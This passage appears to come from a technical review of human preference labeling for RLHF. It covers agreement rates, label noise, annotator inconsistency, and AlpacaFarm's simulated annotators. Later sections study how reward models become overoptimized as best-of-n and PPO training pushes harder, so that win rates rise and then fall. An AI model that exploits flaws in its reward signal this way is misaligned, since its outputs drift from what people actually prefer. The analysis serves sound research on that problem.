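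The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 shows that the annotators agreed more often than they would have by guessing. The kappa near 0.9 covers only the labels that the researchers kept, so an experimenter who wants to simulate the annotators needs the unfiltered figure.

The table lists the main rate or rates for each dataset. The conversion in the last column assumes independent errors and one correct answer per comparison. A dash means it doesn't apply.

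| Dataset | Who was compared with whom | Annotators | Ties | Reported agreement | Implied label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | Labelers with each other; researchers with each other | At least 21 labelers | Excluded against researchers | 72%; 73 ± 4% | 17%; 16% |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other; held-out labelers with each other | About 40 training labelers, plus a held-out group | Encouraged | 72.6 ± 1.5%; 77.3 ± 1.3% | 16%; 13% |
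| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 20 workers gave 80% of the data | None in the dataset | About 63% | 25% if researchers err equally; 37% if they never err |
| AlpacaFarm | One crowdworker with the majority of three others | 16 | Forced choice | 66% | 26% |
| MT-bench, first turn | Labelers with each other | 58 | Allowed | 63% with ties; 81% without | 22%; 11% |
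| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other | Crowdworkers | Two-way choice assumed | Helpfulness 69.00%; safety 66.53%; overall 61.65% | 19%; 21%; 26% |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | 227 | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | About 1,000 | Possible in scores; forced in direct choices | Weighted kappa 0.389 from scores; 0.489 from direct choices | – |
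| HelpSteer3-Preference | The three closest of three to five ratings | More than 6,400 | Forced choice | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering | – |
| TaP | Three doctoral students with each other | 3 | Allowed | 76.67% to 80.00% | 10% to 14% |
| *SHARD* | Three crowdworkers per pair | Crowdworkers | Allowed | Kappa 0.48 | About 20% if verdicts are equally common |

### What changes the rate

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's training labelers partly for how well they handled sensitive material and partly for how often they ranked answers as its researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The held-out labelers came from the same vendors and took no screening test, yet their rate of agreement with each other was almost 5 percentage points higher than the training labelers'. This shows that unscreened labelers can reach a high agreement rate, but not that screening is useless, because the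 two groups may have judged different pairs.

HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't show whether annotators' qualifications affect agreement either. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for the science and mathematics questions and work experience for the programming questions, but neither for the general ones. The weighted kappas were 0.894, 0.897 and 0.896. The data had been heavily filtered, which could easily have removed any difference between the groups.

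After collecting the summarization data, Stiennon and colleagues removed the labels of workers with poor agreement, but this did not improve the reward model. Labels that workers had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, though including them still improved the reward model.

Discussion has a much larger effect. OpenAI's researchers agreed 95% of the time after talking comparisons over. The formula can't be used to convert that figure into an error rate of less than 3%, because people who have just settled on an answer together are not giving independent judgments. The same problem affects review by a second person. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the weighted kappa for the helpfulness scores of single answers rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review each annotation. The reviewers may have corrected real mistakes or moved unusual scores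 toward the ones they expected.

The same annotators agree more often when the pairs are easier to compare. In the summarization project, agreement between researchers rose from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. Labelers comparing summaries of news articles agreed 66.9% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 21%.

The same project also created pairs with a known better answer by having labelers make small edits to improve a summary. Other people who compared the two versions preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. Either people miss some improvements that involve cutting, or they don't always consider them improvements.

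A majority vote makes labels more reliable without changing the annotators or the pairs. In the summarization data, using the majority label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had an error rate of 16%, the labels' error rate fell from about 18% to about 10%. However, the three labels used on one pair could have covered three different pairs.

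A reward model can average out some mistakes because it learns from many workers' labels. On the 320 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers labeled, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If errors were independent, the model was slightly more accurate by the researchers' standard than the crowdworkers whose choices it had learned to predict.

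Language models can also help label preference data, though results vary. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when language models labeled pairs under human guidance, their labels matched the original human labels more often than labels from people alone or from language models alone.

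### Noise ratios estimated by a model

Some papers estimate label noise from a model's predictions instead of by comparing annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, and took the share of flagged samples as the estimated noise ratio.

| Dataset | Labels from | Estimated noise ratio |
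|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 38.97% |
| SHP (online forums) | People | 47.77% |

These ratios measure how well a model can predict the labels. If all annotators share a bias, the model can learn it and will not flag the biased labels. If a minority of annotators consistently prefers short answers, the model may flag their choices as errors even though they labeled accurately. UltraFeedback's low ratio could simply mean that GPT-4, which supplied the labels, was consistent.

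The format of the data may explain much of the difference between the datasets. For the three with low ratios, the paper used ratings of individual answers, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. An answer's result in a comparison depends on its rival, since a mediocre answer beats a bad one but loses to a good one. The paper's reward model scores each answer without the other as input, so it can't predict this and may treat correct labels as noise. SHP's ratio of nearly 48% is close to what one would expect if the model could hardly predict the labels.

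Measured agreement gives quite different results. PKU-SafeRLHF's 1.44% refers to ratings of how severe a harm is, while the crowdworkers of *Safe RLHF* had implied error rates of around 20% when they compared answers. The two methods give closer results for HH-RLHF. If crowdworkers mislabeled 39% of comparisons and researchers never erred, the two groups would agree 61% of the time, which is compatible with the measured 63%. If the researchers mislabeled 16%, agreement would be only 57%, just below the plausible range of 58% to 68%.

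*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate annotators' reliability from their actual disagreements. The method estimates the true verdict for each pair from the votes, uses those verdicts to estimate each annotator's reliability, then uses the reliabilities to improve the verdicts, repeating these steps until the results settle. The average estimated reliability was 0.646 for MultiPref's 227 annotators and 0.617 for HelpSteer2.

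The reliability score averages an annotator's accuracy on pairs where the true verdict is A, B or a tie, and gives all three equal weight however common they are, so a score of 0.646 doesn't mean that 35% of the labels are wrong. Someone who guessed at random would score 0.33, and someone who always picked the better answer but never recognized a tie would score 0.67. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the data in place of an annotator's identity. This gave them six positions to represent about 1,000 people, so the scores, which ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, can't measure any one person's reliability.

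The number of ties also depends on how votes are combined. In MultiPref, 12% of pairs were ties when every vote counted equally, compared with 29% when Huang and colleagues weighted the same votes by estimated reliability.

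## Telling inconsistency from lasting differences between people

Two annotators may pick different answers because one of them misread something, the answers are about equally good, one of them would choose differently on another day, or they want different things from a chatbot. An agreement rate does not distinguish between these causes. Researchers can ask the same people to judge the same pairs of answers again to find out how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

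### Two groups with the same agreement rate

Suppose four careless annotators with identical preferences judge the same 100 comparisons, and each picks the wrong answer on a random 20% of them. By the conversion formula, any two annotators agree 68% of the time.

Now suppose four other annotators never make mistakes, but two prefer short answers and two prefer long ones. This difference leads the two groups to opposite choices on 48 of the 100 comparisons. Annotators in the same group always agree, and annotators in different groups agree on the other 52 comparisons. Of the six possible pairs, two are within a group and four are across groups, so average agreement is (2 × 100 + 4 × 52)/6, which is also 68%.

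If everyone does the task again a month later, the divided annotators make all the same choices, while the careless annotators make the same choice only 68% of the time because their mistakes fall on different comparisons.

In this example a researcher could also find the camps without a second round, because some annotators always agree with each other and others agree only about half the time. This requires identifiable annotators who judged many of the same comparisons, and HelpSteer2, for example, doesn't identify its annotators. It also requires people's preferences to fall into camps. If each person instead held a stable minority view on their own random set of 20 comparisons, the votes would look exactly like the careless group's, and only repeat judgments could tell the two apart.

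*NUTMEG* (2025) can partly substitute for repeats. This statistical model uses annotators' known group memberships to infer a separate label for each group, and it also estimates each annotator's competence. On synthetic data, it recovered the groups' different labels and still identified spammers. However, it depends on researchers having recorded the groups that matter, and a preference for short answers or one person's private taste is unlikely to follow a demographic category.

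Repeat judgments also allow a more precise calculation. Let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator i picks the first answer in a given comparison, let S be how often people agree with themselves, and let A be how often they agree with each other. If repeat judgments are independent, then

$$S - A = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_i - p_j)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over comparisons and over pairs of different annotators. The gap is zero if everyone has the same probabilities, as in the careless group, and 32 points in the divided group. Disagreement between people, 1 − A, is therefore the sum of within-person inconsistency, 1 − S, and between-person difference, S − A. If people remember their earlier choices, S comes out too high and the calculation overstates the lasting differences.

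The gap is also zero when everyone is torn between two equally good answers, so it can't distinguish slips from near-ties. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at which pairs people change their minds about. Slips cause changes even on easy pairs, whereas near-ties cause them mostly on pairs whose answers are close in quality.

### What repeat judgments have found

Researchers seldom have annotators label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 relevant ones that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive, then labeled the same items again two weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time, and the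 most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time.

By the formula, 25.8 of the 33.3 points of disagreement come from inconsistency and only 7.5 from lasting differences. About three quarters of the disagreement would therefore have remained if all 16 people had shared the same tendencies. But the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, and none of the tasks involved choosing the better of two answers.

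Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use the two rates together to explain why people disagree about an item. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they don't agree with themselves either, the item is probably ambiguous, or the annotators were careless. To test this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed on some tasks (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks), and their final labels did not explain the agreement rates. Inconsistency can still be distinguished from lasting differences without this test, but the reasons for the disagreement remain unclear.

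*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected repeat judgments on actual preference comparisons. The study tested whether people like chatbots to use personal facts about them. Participants saw two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to such facts and one without. They rated the pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

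| Original preference | Same answer preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Near-ties would produce this pattern, since people should waver most when they barely prefer one answer. But the two rates differ by 15 points with a standard error of about 11, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the judgments came from ten people. People also failed to repeat even a strong preference about a quarter of the time.

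Participants did not necessarily reverse their choice on the other 24 comparisons, because they could switch to "about the same". In the study's filtered data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, participants reversed their choice on 10 or 11 comparisons and kept it on 83% of those where they still had a preference. For two judgments by one person, the conversion formula turns a repeat rate of 68% into an error rate of 20%, and 83% into about 9%. Nobody can calculate the gap S − A for this study, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no one else rated the same pairs.

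Small changes of mind can matter more in a preference comparison than in other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later repeated 24 of these judgments with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 cases, and the average change was 0.33 points, so the other eight ratings must have moved by one point each. That is close to perfect stability on a similarity scale, but an equally small shift can reverse the label in a forced choice between two nearly equal answers.

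Other studies give some idea of what slips and indecision look like. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowdworker from a large set of image labels with 94.9% average accuracy. The worker was almost perfect for the first 120 or so of 200 images, then deteriorated sharply, and also failed four of ten attention checks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators and found that they gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches. The increase was steady for two of them, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became common.

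*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the two answers in preference comparisons. Annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while those who reread text agreed more often. Going back and forth suggests that annotators found the choice difficult, not that they were careless.

### Indirect evidence about consistency

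Some figures described as human consistency measure disagreement between people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions. Each pair appeared in both orders, but the two orders went to different students so that no one could answer from memory. The students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when all the answers came from one model. These rates therefore combine each person's inconsistency, lasting differences between people and any effect of the order. They confirm that people disagree more when answers are close in quality. The students also needed more time for those pairs (10.4 minutes each instead of 7.3).

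Feng and colleagues counted how many verdicts would have to change before the answers to a question formed a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 of 30 verdicts for the easier set and 6.5 for the harder one. They interpret this as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences logically consistent, but a group can produce the same result even if each person in it is consistent. Suppose one student ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C and the third C with A, their verdicts favor A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking fits. Most of the required changes come from the conflicting pairs, since each conflict needs at least one change. With 15 pairs per question, conflicts account for at least 2.2 changes in the easier set and 5.0 in the harder one.

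Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. The pairs came from two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which fits the overall rate of 20% only if annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few.

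In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the answer were identical each time. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and another 14 to people forming one on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Some choices may have an even weaker basis, since *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators can fail to notice when researchers swap the answer they chose for the other one.

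All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how often people rescore identical content differently. Scores can also drift without any change in preference, as when someone scores every answer 20 points lower in the evening but still prefers the same answer.

Repeating a prompt can also fail to reveal that an annotator rates similar prompts inconsistently. One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is about as dangerous, but it sounds more like an engineering question. If the wording has a stable effect on this annotator, they would give the same two ratings every time.

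Annotators in the more consistent half of the PluriHarms group rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgments. Some of this association may be an artifact of the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

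### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to what they call individual predilections. Three of them read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
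| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |

One of the vague prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other displayed a database's command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings.

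Such differences make it plausible that people disagree because they want different things. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the pairs, without asking the annotators to judge them again. Annotators could disagree about a pair that differs in length because some always prefer the shorter answer, or because some prefer it only when they are tired. The table therefore shows what people disagree about but not how stable their opinions are.

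Stable disagreement can also come from different interpretations of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both annotators would pass a repeat test. If they really want different things, a developer might train separate reward models for them, but if they only understood the word differently, clearer instructions would help more.

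Standard reward models largely miss these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, scored sharply divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie.

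Reward models trained on every annotator's label, instead of only the majority's, still failed to identify the pairs that divided annotators. In principle the extra labels should help, because the Bradley–Terry loss on a two-to-two split is lowest when both answers get the same score. To test whether the models could identify divided pairs in new data, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a sharply divided pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen other pair. For Bradley–Terry models trained on all the labels, this happened 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, while chance would give 50%. The results may have fallen below chance because the other pairs include some that annotators agreed were ties, which should also have small gaps.

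A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer did somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the distribution of annotators' verdicts, which ranged from a significant preference for one answer to a significant preference for the other. It identified divided pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual annotators' choices about as accurately as the standard models. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, so it can't come only from mistakes that are equally likely on every pair.

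### Errors that annotators share

Annotators may also change their judgments together. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or repeated exposure to disturbing material could lead annotators to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and little is known about the people who compare chatbot answers.

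The arithmetic shows why such a shift would matter even if it were small. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability that they pick the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability changes from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With illustrative values of f = 0.2 and $\delta$ = 0.15, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. Collecting more labels measures this shift more precisely but does not remove it. A reward model that fits the new split scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher than the other answer. With a KL penalty of $\beta$ = 0.1, the shift would multiply the ratio of the comforting answer's probability to the other's by about 3.3 under the ideal optimized policy.

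Quality checks based on agreement could easily miss the problem, because annotators who work under the same conditions would tend to make the same shifted choices, and their agreement might even rise. Repeating a judgment would reveal the shift only if the person's condition had changed in between. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore recommend checking whether preferences drift over a session or after a run of sensitive prompts.

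### What random label flips can imitate

Random label flips are a good imitation of the careless group. If a share p of annotators would pick an answer and the flip rate is f, the share of labels in its favor becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a unanimous preference becomes 80% and a 60% majority becomes 56%. As long as the flip rate is below one half, every majority shrinks but none reverses, so with enough labels a reward model can still learn which answer most people prefer. A shared shift in one direction can reverse a majority, for example by turning a 49% minority into a 52% majority.

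Random flips also ignore the content of the answers, so other sources of disagreement need different simulations.

| Source of disagreement | When the same person judges again | Suitable simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | The choice sometimes changes, even on easy pairs | Flip labels at random |
| Near-ties | The choice often changes, mainly on close pairs | Randomize labels on close pairs only |
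| Judgments formed on the spot | The choice changes with whatever the person has in mind | Vary one annotator's criteria from one judgment to the next |
| Stable opposed preferences | The choice stays the same | Give annotators different, fixed criteria |
| Shift from working conditions | The choice changes if the conditions do | Move many annotators' labels in the same direction on the affected prompts |

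In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used random flips to represent within-person inconsistency and 13 different simulated annotators to represent differences between people. At their flip rate of 25%, an annotator with otherwise fixed preferences would repeat a choice 62.5% of the time. The ten people in the memory study repeated their choices at least 68% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20% or less.

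## AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators and what made them overoptimize

AlpacaFarm lets researchers compare training methods on cheap simulated labels before they pay for human ones. This only works if a method behaves similarly on both kinds of label, which includes overoptimizing at a similar point. If quality never falls in the simulator, the method given the most computation will look best. Dubois and colleagues found that quality never fell with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, but did eventually fall with labels from a noisier simulator. Unlike the single prompt, the noisier simulator used varied annotators and randomly flipped some labels. The flips accounted for most of the effect, so the result doesn't by itself show that annotator disagreement causes overoptimization.

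### Building the simulator

All the experiments start from the same model. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The trained model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and each pair received one preference label.

The simulator's labels come from 13 annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the number of comparisons presented at once and the format of the verdict. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also include a preference about length, one for long answers and the other for short ones. All 13 sample their output with some randomness, so the same annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair.

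AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the researchers randomized the order. ChatGPT often gave no usable verdict, replying, for example, that neither answer was better and that it depended on personal preference. The researchers reduced the probability of words such as "Neither" and asked for a short explanation along with the verdict.

For each training comparison, the simulator draws one of the 13 annotators at random. Half of the time, it instead picks the preferred output at random, which flips 25% of the labels. Random picks don't require a call to a language model, so they reduce the cost of a thousand labels from about $12 to about $6. A thousand labels from crowdworkers cost about $300.

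The pool represents differences between people, and the flips represent each person's inconsistency. A reward model can't separate the two, because it is trained on one label per pair with no record of which annotator gave it. It can only learn how likely a randomly drawn label is to favor each answer. However, the pool produces disagreement on pairs that divide the 13 annotators, while the flips are equally likely on all pairs, including those with an obvious winner.

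AlpacaFarm measures quality by comparing each trained model's answers to 805 test instructions with Davinci003's answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. In simulation, the same 13 annotators act as judges, but without the random label flips, which would only make differences between models harder to see. Flipping 25% of the labels would change win rates of 36.7% and 46.8% to 43.4% and 48.4%, halving the gap.

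### The human labels

For the human version of the experiment, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The 16 selected workers had passed a test of 25 comparisons. Most of the paper's five student authors had agreed on the right choice for each one, so the test mainly checked how workers handled fairly clear cases. The researchers later dropped one worker who matched GPT-4's choices only about half the time, no better than guessing.

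Workers could rate an answer as better or only slightly better, with instructions to use the second option as little as possible. They used it for about 18% of comparisons. The reward model's training data did not distinguish between the two ratings, so a slight preference between two answers that differed only in punctuation counted as much as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one.

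Crowdworkers also judged the models trained on these labels, so the human experiment, like the simulated one, used the same kind of annotator both to label the data and to evaluate the models.

### What happened as optimization got stronger

AlpacaFarm trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with best-of-n sampling, PPO and expert iteration. Expert iteration picks the best of n answers to each of many new instructions, then trains the language model on those answers. With human labels, AlpacaFarm tested PPO after 40, 80 and 200 steps and the other two methods with n set to 4, 16 and 128.

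With human labels, PPO raised the win rate from 44.3% to 55.1%, but further training lowered it. Best-of-n also rose and then fell, while expert iteration leveled off. The noisy simulator produced a similar pattern, with PPO rising from 36.7% to 46.8% before it declined. In both cases, PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps and best-of-n peaked at around n = 16. By the standard formula, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the starting model, so overoptimization began early.

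For the third set of labels, GPT-4 used a single prompt and always gave its most probable output. With these labels, the win rate kept rising for all three methods. Best-of-1,024 did far better than PPO, although PPO was the best method with human labels. A researcher who relied on this simulator would have picked the wrong method and optimized for too long.

Each human curve has only three measurements beyond the starting model, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a drop of two or three percentage points between neighboring models could easily be chance. The fall is more convincing because both PPO and best-of-n show it.

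Dubois and colleagues report a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024. The figure of 1,024 is probably a mistake, since the paper's list of answer lengths for models trained on human labels stops at best-of-128. If both values of n were correct, the win rate of best-of-n would hardly have declined with human data.

The PPO curves are also harder to compare across label sources than the best-of-n curves, because AlpacaFarm used a KL penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. Some reduction makes sense, because noisier labels produce smaller score differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error rate of e on a pair gives a score gap of log((1 − e)/e). The disagreement figures below imply error rates of about 8% for the GPT-4 prompt, 26% for people and 35% for the noisy simulator, which give gaps of 2.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The ranges of the plotted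 scores are roughly proportional to these gaps, at about 2 points for GPT-4 labels, 1 for human labels and 0.75 for noisy simulated labels.

By this calculation, a penalty of 0.02 for human labels corresponds to about 0.012 for the noisy simulator. The actual penalty was six times weaker than that, so PPO was probably freer to drift in the simulation. The researchers note that the right value also depends on when training stops. They used best-of-n, which has no such penalty, for their more detailed tests of what caused the fall.

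### Equal agreement with people, different consistency

Lower agreement with people doesn't explain why the GPT-4 prompt behaved differently. It matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker did so 66% of the time. The paper also reports 65% for the whole pool, and another GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool from the same project, lists AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator at 66.4% and people at 65.7%. These rates are a weak test of whether an annotator resembles people, since a rule that always picks the longer answer reaches 62.2%.

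The researchers suspected that overoptimization depended on how consistent the labels were. Inconsistent labels make a worse reward model, which is easier to overoptimize. They measured consistency by how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. According to *AlpacaEval*, they used about 650 comparisons.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority of three others |
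|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 annotators with 25% flips | 0.43 |

A GPT-4 prompt without random sampling can still give different judgments on the same pair of answers, because the order of the answers changes and the other comparisons in the prompt can change too. The size of this effect is uncertain. *AlpacaEval* lists what appears to be the same annotator at 0.193, almost twice the figure in the paper.

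GPT-4 and an individual crowdworker differ from the human majority about equally often, but for different reasons. Much of GPT-4's disagreement with people is consistent. If GPT-4 regularly prefers a style that people don't, the reward model can learn that preference as easily as any other, and GPT-4 will then favor outputs in that style when it acts as judge. Disagreement among crowdworkers instead gives the reward model contradictory examples.

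The simulated pool also has stable preferences that differ from the crowdworkers'. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels and found that they differed on 38% of comparisons. If the pool and the crowdworkers had the same underlying preferences and made only independent mistakes, voting would cancel many of these mistakes, and under the equal-error model the two majorities would differ on about 24%. Some of the excess could come from pairs so close that voting doesn't help, but the rest must reflect different preferences.

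With the flips added, the two majorities differed on 35% of comparisons, down from 38%. Random flips can't make an annotator agree more with people, so the drop must be sampling error, and differences of about three points in these measurements mean little.

### Separating the flips from the variety

The paper's main comparison changes two things at once, since the noisy simulator had both varied annotators and flips, and the GPT-4 prompt had neither. In a talk, Dubois and colleagues also presented the two together, as a "noisy pooled" simulator that captures the overfitting seen with human labels. However, an experiment in the paper's appendix shows that variety among annotators wasn't necessary to reproduce this overfitting.

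For this experiment, the researchers trained four reward models and used each for best-of-n sampling, increasing n to 1,024. The table's disagreement figure for GPT-4 with flips is calculated from the equal-error model and does not appear in the paper.

| Training labels | Judge | Disagreement with the majority of three others | Win rate as n increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Same GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | Keeps rising |
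| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | Same GPT-4 prompt, no flips | About 0.38 | Appears to rise, then fall |
| Pool of 13 | Pool of 13 | 0.26 | Keeps rising |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | Pool of 13, no flips | 0.43 | Rises, then falls most strongly |

Training on the varied pool's labels did not lead to overoptimization without label flips, even though those labels contradicted each other far more often than labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. Training on the single prompt's labels did seem to lead to overoptimization once the researchers added flips. Variety was therefore not necessary for overoptimization, and the amount in this pool was not sufficient to cause it. In the conference version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues attribute most of the effect to label noise.

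The effect of the flips is fairly well isolated, because adding them changes the training labels but not the judge. The effect of variety is less well isolated, because replacing GPT-4 with the pool changes both. Either change could explain the stronger fall in the last row. So could the total amount of noise, since 25% flips raise the label error rate to about 29% for GPT-4 and 35% for the pool.

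The experiment also provides little evidence about variety among people. The 13 annotators disagreed less than crowdworkers did, and most of their differences depended on which of three OpenAI models they used. Only the two prompts about length gave annotators a different standard for a good answer. Crowdworkers with different needs could disagree in ways that this pool never did, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model trained on their labels would overoptimize without random noise.

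### Whether a human level of noise was enough

The researchers tested flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the smallest that produced a fall in the win rate, not because they had measured that rate in people. The simulated curve therefore resembles the human one partly because the rate was chosen to produce a fall. The resemblance shows that random noise can produce such a curve, but not that crowdworkers' labels contain this much noise or that noise caused the human curve.

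The disagreement figures are not specific evidence for 25% either, since a flip rate of roughly 10% to 12% would have matched the crowdworkers' disagreement. Of the rates tested, 17.5% is the closest to that range and offers a better test. The paper gives no disagreement figure for this rate, but the conversion formula gives one.

Flipping 17.5% of the labels would raise the pool's error rate from 20% to

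$$e' = 0.20 \times 0.825 + 0.80 \times 0.175 = 0.305.$$

A majority of three such labels is wrong about 22% of the time, so a fourth label disagrees with it with probability

$$0.305 \times 0.78 + 0.695 \times 0.22 \approx 0.39.$$

| Labels | Error rate (calculated) | Disagreement with the majority of three others | Fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, no flips | 20% | 0.26 (measured) | No |
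| Crowdworkers | 26% | 0.35 (measured) | Yes |
| Pool, 17.5% flips | 30.5% | 0.39 (calculated) | No |
| Pool, 25% flips | 35% | 0.43 (measured) | Yes |
| Pool, 35% flips | 41% | 0.48 (calculated) | Yes |

If these figures are right, the pool with 17.5% flips was noisier than the crowdworkers, yet its win rate didn't fall as the human win rate did. Random noise at the human level may therefore not be enough to explain the human decline by itself.

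The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If all of the pool's original disagreement came from coin tosses on hard pairs, the result would be 0.37 instead of 0.39. The human figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points, so 0.37 is at least about as high, but not clearly higher.

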